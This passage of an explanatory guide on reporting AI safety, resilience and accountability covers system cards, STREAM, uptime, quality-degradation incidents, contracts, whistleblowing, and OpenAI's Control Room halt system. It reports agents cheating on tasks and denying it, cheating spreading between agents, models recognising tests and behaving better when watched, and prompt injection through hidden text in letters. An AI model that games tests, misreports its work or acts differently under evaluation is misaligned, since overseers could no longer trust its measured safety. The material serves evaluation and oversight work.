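| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A customer can safely conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 cheat much more than GPT-6.2 Astra in situations like these. If she wants an agent to run unattended, that is a good reason to rule both out or ask their developers for an explanation. The developer's name is a poor guide to how much a model cheats, since the rates for Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

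She can conclude less from the smaller differences. Faisal gives the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0% is just outside that range, but it has an interval too, so the two models could be equally honest.

The average can also hide differences between scenarios. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as an agent that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. Whether the first agent suits a customer depends on how often her work resembles the scenario where it cheats. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a customer can look for the ones closest to her own tasks.

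She cannot treat 0.8% as the rate at which GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat in her office, because cheating depends heavily on the task and on what the agent can gain by it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the UK's AISI gave five frontier models difficult cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked.

A customer who plans to run a team of agents needs safety tests of teams, because an agent's surroundings also affect its behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. Of those that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated themselves, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks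 of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Finally, the score covers only one hazard. Google's newest models did much better on a different Gray Swan test, which measures resistance to instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. A customer may also want to bear in mind that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. Even so, she can use the score to compare 20 models on the same test, which she cannot do with the developers' own cards.

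### Two cards on biological weapons

Developers use different tests, which makes their cards harder to compare. Both Anthropic and OpenAI report on whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and they divide the risk in similar ways. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defined "High" capability as giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. "Critical" capability included enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

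The two companies also reached similar conclusions in November 2026. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted this in his review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra at High for biology and chemistry.

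OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes it easier to trace a rating back to its evidence. It has one section for the tests OpenAI used to assess High biological capability, another for Critical, and a third for "additional informational assessments", so a biologist who thinks the model should be rated Critical knows which section to read first.

Some of the tests are too small or too new to support a rating. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot have read the answers during training. But so few results give an imprecise score. If each result were a single yes-or-no question and the model got 15 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from 50%,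 the score expected from guessing, to 86%. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and readers should treat it that way.

Anthropic releases one model in two forms with different safeguards, so where its cards report the same test on both, a reader can see how much difference the safeguards make. According to the card for the previous pair, Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards in high-risk areas such as biology, while Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards. The reader has to check which form each result describes, though, since a figure for Mythos may greatly understate how safe Fable is.

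Anthropic also relies on comparisons between models. In the summary of its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, it assesses alignment risk, the danger that a model will pursue goals its developer did not intend, largely by comparison with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's risk as very low, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed "no new concerning alignment properties". This argument is reasonable and saves space, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5, and a reader who wants to check the conclusion has to read both cards.

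The labels are easy to misread. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a rating of High described what a model could do before safeguards, and OpenAI had to have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing the model. Customers could mistake the rating for a warning. Neither company's rating gives the probability that anyone will come to harm.

### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests of AI models in enough detail for outsiders to judge the tests' quality. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: what threat the test relates to, how the test was built and scored, how the testers got the model to perform at its best, how the model did, how people did on the same test, and how the company interpreted the results. Developers can use the standard as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to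 grade a report. McCaslin and colleagues also wrote examples to follow, because an instruction such as "describe the scoring method" doesn't specify how much detail to give.

The category on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of the model, is probably the least familiar to outsiders. A model may fail a test because it lacks the knowledge, or because the testers gave it one attempt, no search tool and a poorly worded prompt. Criminals with plenty of time would get better results. A company that wants to show its model is *not* dangerous benefits from weak testing, so readers need to know how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed.

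Comparing the model with people matters almost as much. A model's score of 40% sounds poor if the reader doesn't know that specialists scored 22% on the same questions.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from the spring of 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, so each company could have improved its report by copying from the others. None did well at giving examples of the test material or listing the elicitation conditions in full. The comparison was a little unfair, since the companies had written the reports before the standard existed.

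STREAM grades the report, not the model. A company could meet all 28 criteria while reporting a worrying result or perfectly describing an irrelevant test. The first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method, and not experiments in which people try to do something with a model's help.

### Benchmarks and people

Such experiments can give a very different picture. The 22% above comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Anthropic was still using the test in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5. From the scores alone, a reader might conclude that o3 would help a beginner more than an expert would.

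In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether that help makes a difference in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One group of 77 could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other 76 had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, participants attempted five laboratory tasks, such as growing cells, that together represented the main stages of a complex procedure with viruses. Hong and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

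Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not significantly so. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

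A company would be wrong to cite this trial as proof that AI gives novices no dangerous help. Only nine people finished, so the true effect of AI could be anything from lowering the completion rate by about 9 percentage points to raising it by 6, and a 6-point rise would nearly double the rate. The models tested are also now well over a year old, and trained biologists might make much better use of the same advice than novices. The trial does show that a model can score highly on a benchmark and still give little or no practical benefit. The models could answer questions, but novices still had to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out the work by hand.

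Trials like this are too slow and expensive to run for every release. A sensible compromise is to run benchmarks each time and a human trial occasionally, and to state in the card how old the last trial is and how much better the current model scores than the model used in that trial.

### Why good results can mislead

A company can follow all of this advice and still publish a misleading number if the test is faulty. Tests can be faulty partly because models often recognise them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

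A measured failure rate can be too low if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails those, but fails 5% of the time otherwise. The company would measure a failure rate of 0.5%, while its customers would experience a rate close to 5%. Running more tests would not correct the error, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.5%.

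OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on this problem, which it calls "metagaming". Six days after publication, OpenAI revised its account of verbalized metagaming, in which a model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering) includes reasoning about how it will be graded. OpenAI can count these cases because the model writes the reasoning down, but the count is a minimum because it misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing so. A card should give the share of runs in which the model showed signs of recognising the test, and the failure rate in the remaining runs. OpenAI also tries to make its tests harder to recognise, for example by simulating how its own staff use its coding tool.

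In the same revision, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Other developers could usefully copy this warning.

Test questions can also end up in the training data. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI admitted that two of its tests of resistance to hidden instructions used some of the same data as the training, and so could not show how the model would handle new attacks. Disclosures like this are very useful, but the index by Wan and colleagues suggests that few companies make them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this problem, though that makes them harder for outsiders to criticise.

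An agent with internet access can find the answers during the test instead. NIST calls this solution contamination. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, which fell to 26.1% when passes that involved cheating were removed. NIST had earlier found cheating in just 0.3% of its records for the same family of tasks, but warned that its tool might have missed some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) argues that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect with certainty when an agent uses one.

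It helps to work out whether each fault makes a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. An agent that looks up the solution to a hacking task appears more dangerous than it is, so the company errs on the side of caution. Readers should worry most about faults that make a model look safer than it is, as when it has trained on the questions in a test of good behaviour, or recognises a test and behaves better than usual.

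Developers usually write the threshold, run the tests and decide whether the model has crossed it. They sometimes give their own models high-risk ratings, as when OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the top level, and High for AI self-improvement. But thresholds such as "meaningful help" leave a lot of room for interpretation, and a company with a planned release date has a reason to interpret them leniently. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of safety testing and the independence of outside evaluators, so having outsiders decide is only a partial solution. A company can at least make its judgement easier to challenge by publishing, before the test, a result that would change its mind.

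### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. The author starts with the main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each one. The author also states the assumptions so that critics can challenge them.

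For the hospital, the main claim might be that the summary tool will almost never lead a doctor to prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to. The tool omits an allergy in at most 0.4% of summaries. Suppose that doctors who read the original notes miss one omission in ten, and that the prescribing software misses one in ten of those. An omission would then get past both checks in at most about one summary in 25,000.

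A list of test results would include only the 0.4%. The argument also depends on doctors continuing to check, and they may well stop if the tool is nearly always right. If they start missing nine omissions in ten, the figure rises to about one in 2,800, even though the tool has not changed. A hospital can learn from the safety case that it has to measure how carefully its doctors check, which it could not learn from the test results.

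Some system cards already contain arguments of this kind. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI argues that an attacker must complete a chain of steps to cause severe harm, and that it has placed barriers throughout the chain, so an attacker who gets past one will meet another. This argument is much stronger if the barriers fail independently. If a single jailbreak defeats several at once, they provide little more protection than one barrier would. A full safety case would state the assumption of independence and give evidence for it. Anthropic's argument about Opus 5 could also become a small safety case if Anthropic explained why a model that is no more capable than Fable 5, and shows no new warning signs, cannot be more dangerous.

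A safety case can also go badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, largely because everyone involved had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. They came to treat the work as paperwork to complete. An AI company that has already announced a release date could easily make the same mistake, so it should ask someone who would be happy to see the release delayed to look for flaws in the argument.

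## How to report resilience

A safety test measures a system under conditions its developer chose, but customers also need to know what happens when conditions change. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines a resilient AI system as one that can withstand unexpected events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, or that can keep working through change and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. Security includes resilience, but also covers avoiding and protecting against attacks. A secure system keeps information confidential, prevents tampering and stays available. These definitions are a reasonable place to start, though NIST is revising the framework that contains them.

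A supplier that calls its product "secure and resilient" could mean that the servers rarely go down, that nobody has tricked the model yet, or that there is a backup. Each of these needs its own figure, because improving one can make another worse. For example, a filter that blocks suspicious documents makes the hospital's summary tool harder to attack but also blocks some genuine letters.

| Part | What the hospital needs to know | What the supplier can report |
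|---|---|---|
| Availability | How often will summaries fail to arrive? | Share of requests that succeed, and the longest outage |
| Quality over time | Are summaries still as good as in the original test? | Error rate on the same notes, measured repeatedly |
| Resistance to attack | Can text in a letter make the tool misbehave? | Success rate per attempt and over repeated attempts |
| Behaviour on failure | What will a doctor see when the tool fails? | The message or fallback for each common failure |
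| Recovery | How soon will it work again, and what will be missing? | Time to restore the service, and any lost work |
| Dependence on others | Whose failure would stop the tool? | Essential suppliers, and which of them have a backup |

### Availability

Suppliers usually give availability as the percentage of time that a service is running. Over 30 days, a service with 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes, and one with 99.5% availability for 216 minutes.

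The summary tool may need two services in sequence, such as the supplier's own software, available 99.9% of the time, and a developer's model, available 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, both are running about 99.4% of the time (0.999 × 0.995), and the hospital can expect about 4.3 hours without summaries in a 30-day month. A supplier that quotes only the 99.9% understates the downtime by a factor of six.

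A backup reduces downtime. If the tool can switch between two models that are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both will be down at the same time for about a minute in 30 days. But if the two models run in the same data centre or depend on the same login system, a single fault can stop both. The supplier should disclose what the main service and the backup share, and how long the switch takes.

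The uptime percentage also depends on what counts as downtime. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes an incident on 16 June in which around 10% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 failed over 117 minutes. The service never stopped completely, so there was no downtime if only a full outage counts. Counting only the failed share of requests gives at most about 12 minutes. Counting the whole period gives 117 minutes, nearly three times what 99.9% allows in a month. A contract could use any of these definitions, so a buyer needs to know which one each supplier uses before comparing them.

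Sometimes customers cannot do this calculation. In September, Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) gave the start and end times of an 80-minute period of errors but no error rate. OpenAI warns on its status pages, including *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), that its availability figures combine all models, subscription tiers and types of error. A hospital that uses one model should ask for that model's figure or keep its own count of failed requests.

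### When the answers get worse

Availability figures measure whether an answer arrived. A tool that answered every request with a bad summary would have perfect figures, and doctors might take much longer to notice bad summaries than an outage, because they would still get a fluent page of text.

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company found these reports hard to tell apart from the usual complaints. It began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults.

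The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The other two faults came from changes on 25 and 26 August and disrupted how some models selected the next word. A few people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai characters in the middle.

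Anthropic had confirmed the Sonnet 4 fault by 9 September, five weeks after it began. In a notice quoted that day in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), the company said the fault affected "a small percentage" of requests, with a greater impact from 29 August. The full account came out on 17 September, when the company closed the incident in *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025).

"A small percentage" is a fair description of 0.8% but not of 16%. A company should also report both the share of requests and the share of customers affected, because a fault in a small share of requests can reach many people. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even at a steady 0.8%, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of this, if each message carries the same independent risk. The actual risk was not independent.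 Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users fared much worse than others.

Customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms were much less affected. Anthropic reported that misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect these platforms.

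With these details, a customer could decide what to recheck. If the hospital had used Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic, it could have rechecked the summaries from 31 August first, then the rest from 29 August to 4 September. If it had used Vertex AI, it could reasonably have skipped the recheck. The earlier notice gave the dates, but without the shares the hospital would not have known whether rechecking was worthwhile. It would also have wanted to know how much worse the misrouted answers were, which Anthropic did not report.

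Anthropic disclosed why its own tests had missed the faults. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the tests did not pick up what users were noticing, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. It promised more sensitive tests, which it said it would run continuously on the systems that serve customers.

A customer can run a simple version of this check. Suppose the hospital puts the same 200 notes through the tool every week and a pharmacist counts the missing allergies. At the original rate of 0.2% she would find 0.4 omissions a week on average, and at 2% she would find four. She would probably notice a tenfold increase within a week, but a doubling could go unnoticed for months. NIST's playbook for its framework suggests documenting how much drift from baseline performance is acceptable, and the hospital could write that limit into its contract.

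### The accounts from 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, similarly traces problems with Claude Code to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude seem forgetful, because once a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude kept discarding its earlier reasoning. On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short, and one test later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

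Anthropic published the account on 23 April, nine days after *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints. Anthropic gave the dates and affected models for each change, but not the share of users or requests affected, so customers had less information than in 2025. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits, which was some compensation, since it believed the second fault had made people use up their limits faster. Some customers had already cancelled, and Fortune (2026) quoted one who appreciated the account but still did not trust the company.

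This time Anthropic could immediately rule out a fault in its servers, so the improvements it promised in 2025 may have helped. The new faults were in the Claude Code product, and some employees were using a different version from the one customers had. OpenAI seems to have had a similar problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, its account of investigating complaints about its coding tool, describes moving all its staff to the same setup as outside users. A supplier can usefully disclose whether its own staff use the same version of the product as its customers.

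### Notice of changes and withdrawals

Anthropic deliberately changed the default on 4 March because Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that it appeared to have frozen. The company explained this in a message in the program. When users complained, it added notices at startup and an easier way to change the setting, but most people kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. Few people act on a notice about a setting, so when a change could make answers worse, it is safer to leave existing customers on the old setting until they choose the new one.

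Customers can respond to a change in an AI system only if they know about it. Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, to give less effective help to people developing advanced language models. The 319-page system card (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described this limit as "not visible to the user" and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). That share is small, but it could include most of an AI researcher's work. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible. Claude would now show when it passed a request to the older Opus 4.8, and software connected directly to the model would receive a reason for each refusal.

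Less than seven weeks before the release, Anthropic had written, "We never intentionally degrade our models." The company may not have counted a safeguard as degradation, but a customer who got worse answers would hardly care about the difference. A company that says it never does something should check that claim again before each release.

When a developer withdraws a model, its customers have to act. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o the same day. Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Companies that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API could keep using it throughout.

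The notice period should be long enough for customers to repeat their tests. If a pharmacist needs three minutes to check a summary, 3,000 summaries take 150 hours, or two full weeks for two pharmacists. They also need time to report problems and have the supplier fix them. A useful notice for the hospital might read (the details are invented):

> On 1 March we will move the summary tool to a new model, as version 5.0. You can test it from 15 January and stay on version 4.2 until 31 May. On the same 3,000 notes, version 5.0 left out an allergy in 4 summaries and version 4.2 in 6. This difference could be due to chance. Version 5.0 writes longer summaries, so about 1 in 20 will no longer fit on a one-page discharge letter. During this period we will change either version only to fix security faults, and we will tell you within a day if we do.

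The sentence about the discharge letter gives the hospital time to redesign a form if it has to. Many suppliers would leave the sentence out because the length of a summary has nothing to do with safety.

### Resistance to manipulated inputs

The summary tool reads letters from outside the hospital, which exposes it to prompt injection. Someone could hide an instruction in a letter, perhaps in white text on a white background, for the model to leave out a patient's history of opioid misuse.

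Suppose testers hide instructions in 400 letters and the tool follows the instructions in 8 of them, an attack success rate of 2%. A real attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% after ten attempts and 87% after 100.

The true figure could be very different. Perhaps 8 of the 400 letters contain a trick that always works and the other 392 never will, in which case repeating the same attempts leaves the rate at 2%. Or the attacker may learn from each failure and do much better than 18% by the tenth attempt. The supplier has to measure the rate over repeated attempts, since it cannot calculate it from the rate for one. Its statement might read (again with invented figures):

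> In November 2026, outside testers hid instructions in 400 referral letters. Version 4.2 followed the instructions in 8 letters (2%) at the first attempt. The testers could then read each summary and rewrite the letter, up to ten attempts in all. By the end they had succeeded with 60 letters (15%). We counted an attempt as successful if the summary left out or changed a medical fact. Our filter was on, and it wrongly blocked 3 of 1,000 genuine letters.

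The last figure matters because a filter that blocked every letter would stop every attack. The right number of attempts depends on the setting. A patient can probably send the hospital only a few letters without raising suspicion, but someone attacking a public chatbot can automate thousands of attempts, so its developer should also report the rate after hundreds.

As with the biological weapons filter, the supplier can publish these rates while withholding the wording of the attacks that worked. It may also need to withhold results for particular types of letter until it has fixed the weakest ones. It must still include the date, because attackers keep finding new techniques and a figure from last year may greatly overstate how well the system resists attacks now.

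### Failure, recovery and other suppliers

The supplier should describe what users will see in each common type of failure, including whether a weaker model takes over. When a tool that summarizes patient notes fails, for example, the doctor should be able to tell. She loses a few minutes if an error message appears beside the original notes, but if the allergy field is blank, she may think the patient has no allergies.

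A wrong error message can also mislead customers. OpenAI (2026) described an incident on 2 June in which its systems rejected requests from Codex with the code 429 for about two and a quarter hours. This code normally means that a customer has sent too many requests, so an engineer who saw it might have looked for a fault in her own software. She could learn from OpenAI's account that the rejections were a mistake.

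Engineers usually set recovery targets for how soon the service will be back and how much recent work it may lose. A supplier should give both targets, together with its actual results from past failures or drills. It should also say where a repair has taken effect. Anthropic deployed its fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September 2025. It had finished the rollout on its own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, but had still not finished on Bedrock when it published its account. The hospital's own recovery would take longer, because faulty summaries stay in patients' records until somebody corrects them.

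Some failures start with a supplier's suppliers. One of the three faults in 2025 involved a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. NIST recommends documenting the other systems that an AI system depends on, and those that depend on it. No company can list every component for its customers, but it can name the few whose failure would stop the service, and say which it could replace and how quickly.

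### What financial firms in the EU must obtain

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms to obtain much of this information. Its definition of technology services is broad enough to cover an AI model that a bank uses over the internet. A bank that relies on a supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties.

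Article 30 requires every contract to describe the service and the level of service, state where the supplier will provide it and process data, and set out when the bank can end the agreement. The supplier must also help during an incident connected to its service, either at no extra cost or at a price agreed in advance.

The requirements are stricter when a service supports a critical or important function, such as processing payments. The contract must then set precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets, and the supplier must report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet them. The supplier must also test its contingency plans and let the bank, or someone the bank appoints, inspect and audit it. The bank needs an exit plan, and the contract must require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period while the bank moves it elsewhere.

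The Act does not specify how good a model's answers must be. If a bank negotiates only an availability target, the model could give worse answers for a month without the supplier breaching the contract. The bank should therefore use the requirement for qualitative targets to add an error rate on its own test cases. Financial firms must also keep a register of their technology contracts for their supervisors, who can use it to see how many firms depend on the same supplier. The public sees very little of this material. The hospital has no rights under DORA, but it can copy Article 30 into its own negotiations, and a supplier that sells to European banks will find it hard to argue that it cannot meet the terms.

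### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) is unusually specific about stopping the company's own models. It describes a central system that tracks OpenAI's research jobs, such as training, testing and data processing, and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it.

*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a training job. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models in training. If they find a problem, they can raise an alert or pause the job themselves, depending on the risk. Control Room then marks the job as stopped, and the next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The stop is delayed because this software keeps a temporary copy of each permission. OpenAI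 is trying to remove the delay.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. This is sensible in a laboratory, where an interrupted experiment mostly wastes time and money. In a hospital, the same rule would leave the wards without the software whenever the safety system failed.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier-model research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. Products such as ChatGPT have separate arrangements, so customers should not assume that OpenAI could stop those products within 35 seconds.

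The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to notice a problem. If the monitors took 30 minutes to raise an alert, for example, the halt would add only about 2% to that time. And if an agent had already started a program on another machine, refusing it further output would probably not stop that program.

The explanation of the delay makes the figure plausible, but readers need drill results before they can rely on it. OpenAI could publish how many drills it has run, the slowest time, and how many jobs failed to stop. Even after 300 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Some drills should take place under heavy load or with part of the network down, and an outside observer should choose some of the jobs and times without warning. OpenAI should also explain how it knows that every frontier job is connected to Control Room, which cannot stop a job that bypasses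 it.

After a real emergency, the company could publish when the model first misbehaved, when the monitor raised an alert, when a person or an automated system decided to stop the job, and when the last output appeared. The 35-second promise covers only the time from the decision to the last output.

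## How to report accountability

OpenAI's 35 seconds start when somebody decides to halt a job, so readers also need to know who decides, and who can demand an explanation if the decision comes too late. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in 2007: an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum (a person or body that can ask questions and pass judgement), and may face consequences. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity.

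"We hold ourselves accountable for safe AI" does not meet this definition, because the company is both the actor and the forum. To turn the sentence into a disclosure, the company has to add who must explain what, to whom, and what that person or body can do about a bad answer. The supplier of the hospital's summary tool might write (the details are invented):

> Our medical director decides whether to release each version of the summary tool. Our head of testing can block a release. Only the chief executive can overrule him, and she must give our board and our customers her reasons within 14 days. She has overruled him once, in May 2026. Patients can complain to their hospital or directly to us, and we reply within 20 working days. Last year the tool wrote 200,000 summaries. We received 41 complaints about missing allergies and corrected 38 summaries. Our contract limits what we owe the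 hospital for any error to one year's fees.

The sentence about May 2026 is probably the most useful, because a buyer can ask what the head of testing objected to and whether he was right. The public version can give job titles, since publishing names may expose people to harassment, but the hospital and the regulator should get the names.

### Who can stop a release

Many companies leave unclear who decides whether an AI system is deployed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its reviewers found that OpenAI's leadership could override the company's Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gave its board no power over deployment decisions, and xAI's framework did not specify who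 makes them.

It can be reasonable for executives to have the power to overrule a safety team, since somebody has to make the final decision and the team can be wrong. But if they can overrule it in private, the team is an adviser, and the company should not present it as a check on them. If executives have to explain each override to the board, the board becomes a forum that can hold them accountable, provided it is willing to act on a bad explanation.

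A company's ownership determines who can replace its executives. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its board. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business. Readers should also check who can change such an arrangement. Anthropic's shareholders, for example, can alter the trust's powers if a large enough majority agrees.

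Companies can also change their structure without telling anyone. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a stated purpose of benefiting society and the environment. It gave up that status in May 2024 but still described itself as one in court a year later. Anyone relying on the description would have thought xAI had a legal duty it no longer had.

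### Duties, complaints and liability

The developer of the underlying model, the supplier that built the tool, and the hospital can share responsibility for a bad summary. Each may assume that another is dealing with a problem. A short table in the contract can prevent this.

| Task | Model developer | Tool supplier | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a change of model | Announces it in advance | Repeats its tests and reports the results | Decides when to switch |
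| Look for missing allergies | None | Tests each version | Checks 200 notes a week |
| Correct faulty summaries | Gives the dates of any fault | Identifies the summaries affected | Corrects the records and tells patients |
| Answer a patient's complaint | Answers the supplier's questions | Explains the error to the hospital | Replies to the patient |

The most important entry may be "None", which shows the hospital that the developer does not test for this harm. If the supplier stops testing, only the hospital's own weekly check will remain.

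Suppliers often add a contract term requiring a doctor to check every summary. This can be a sensible safeguard, but it also shifts the blame for errors to the doctor. If she has only forty seconds for each summary, she cannot do what the contract requires, and the hospital should either give her more time or refuse the term.

A complaint route needs an address, a deadline and a description of what a successful complaint can achieve, such as a corrected record or compensation. The number of complaints alone is a poor measure of how many errors occurred. At the 0.2% omission rate in the earlier example, 200,000 summaries would omit about 400 allergies. Forty-one complaints would mean that about nine in ten omissions led to no complaint, probably because most patients never saw the summary or did not know they could complain.

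The liability terms determine who pays for harm. Suppose a hospital pays the supplier $60,000 a year, and a court orders the hospital to pay $2 million to a patient who was injured because an allergy was omitted. If the supplier's liability is limited to one year's fees, the hospital can recover at most $60,000 from it, or 3% of the award. A buyer should know the limit before signing, because it affects both her insurance and the supplier's incentive to prevent errors.

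### Whistleblowers

A forum can only ask about problems it has reason to suspect, and employees often know about them first. The Future of Life Institute sorts companies by whether they publish none, part or all of their whistleblowing policy. The most open companies would also publish how many reports they received, what the reports concerned and what happened next.

The institute's reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable, but they also thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. A company should therefore disclose any such agreement along with its policy, and state whether the agreement allows people to report safety concerns to a regulator.

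California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

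Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. For example, an engineer who builds products might discover a danger by accident but not be protected. A contractor who tests models would probably not be protected either.

California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. It would cover an engineer who reports that her company has published a false risk assessment. SB 53 adds protection for reports of dangers that may be entirely legal, and limiting this added protection to people whose job is to judge such dangers makes some sense.

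The statement "We comply with all whistleblower laws" does not help an engineer who finds a serious danger that breaks no law, and most of the workforce could be without protection in the same situation. A developer can close this gap by extending its whistleblower policy to all staff and contractors, and it should publish exactly whom the policy covers.
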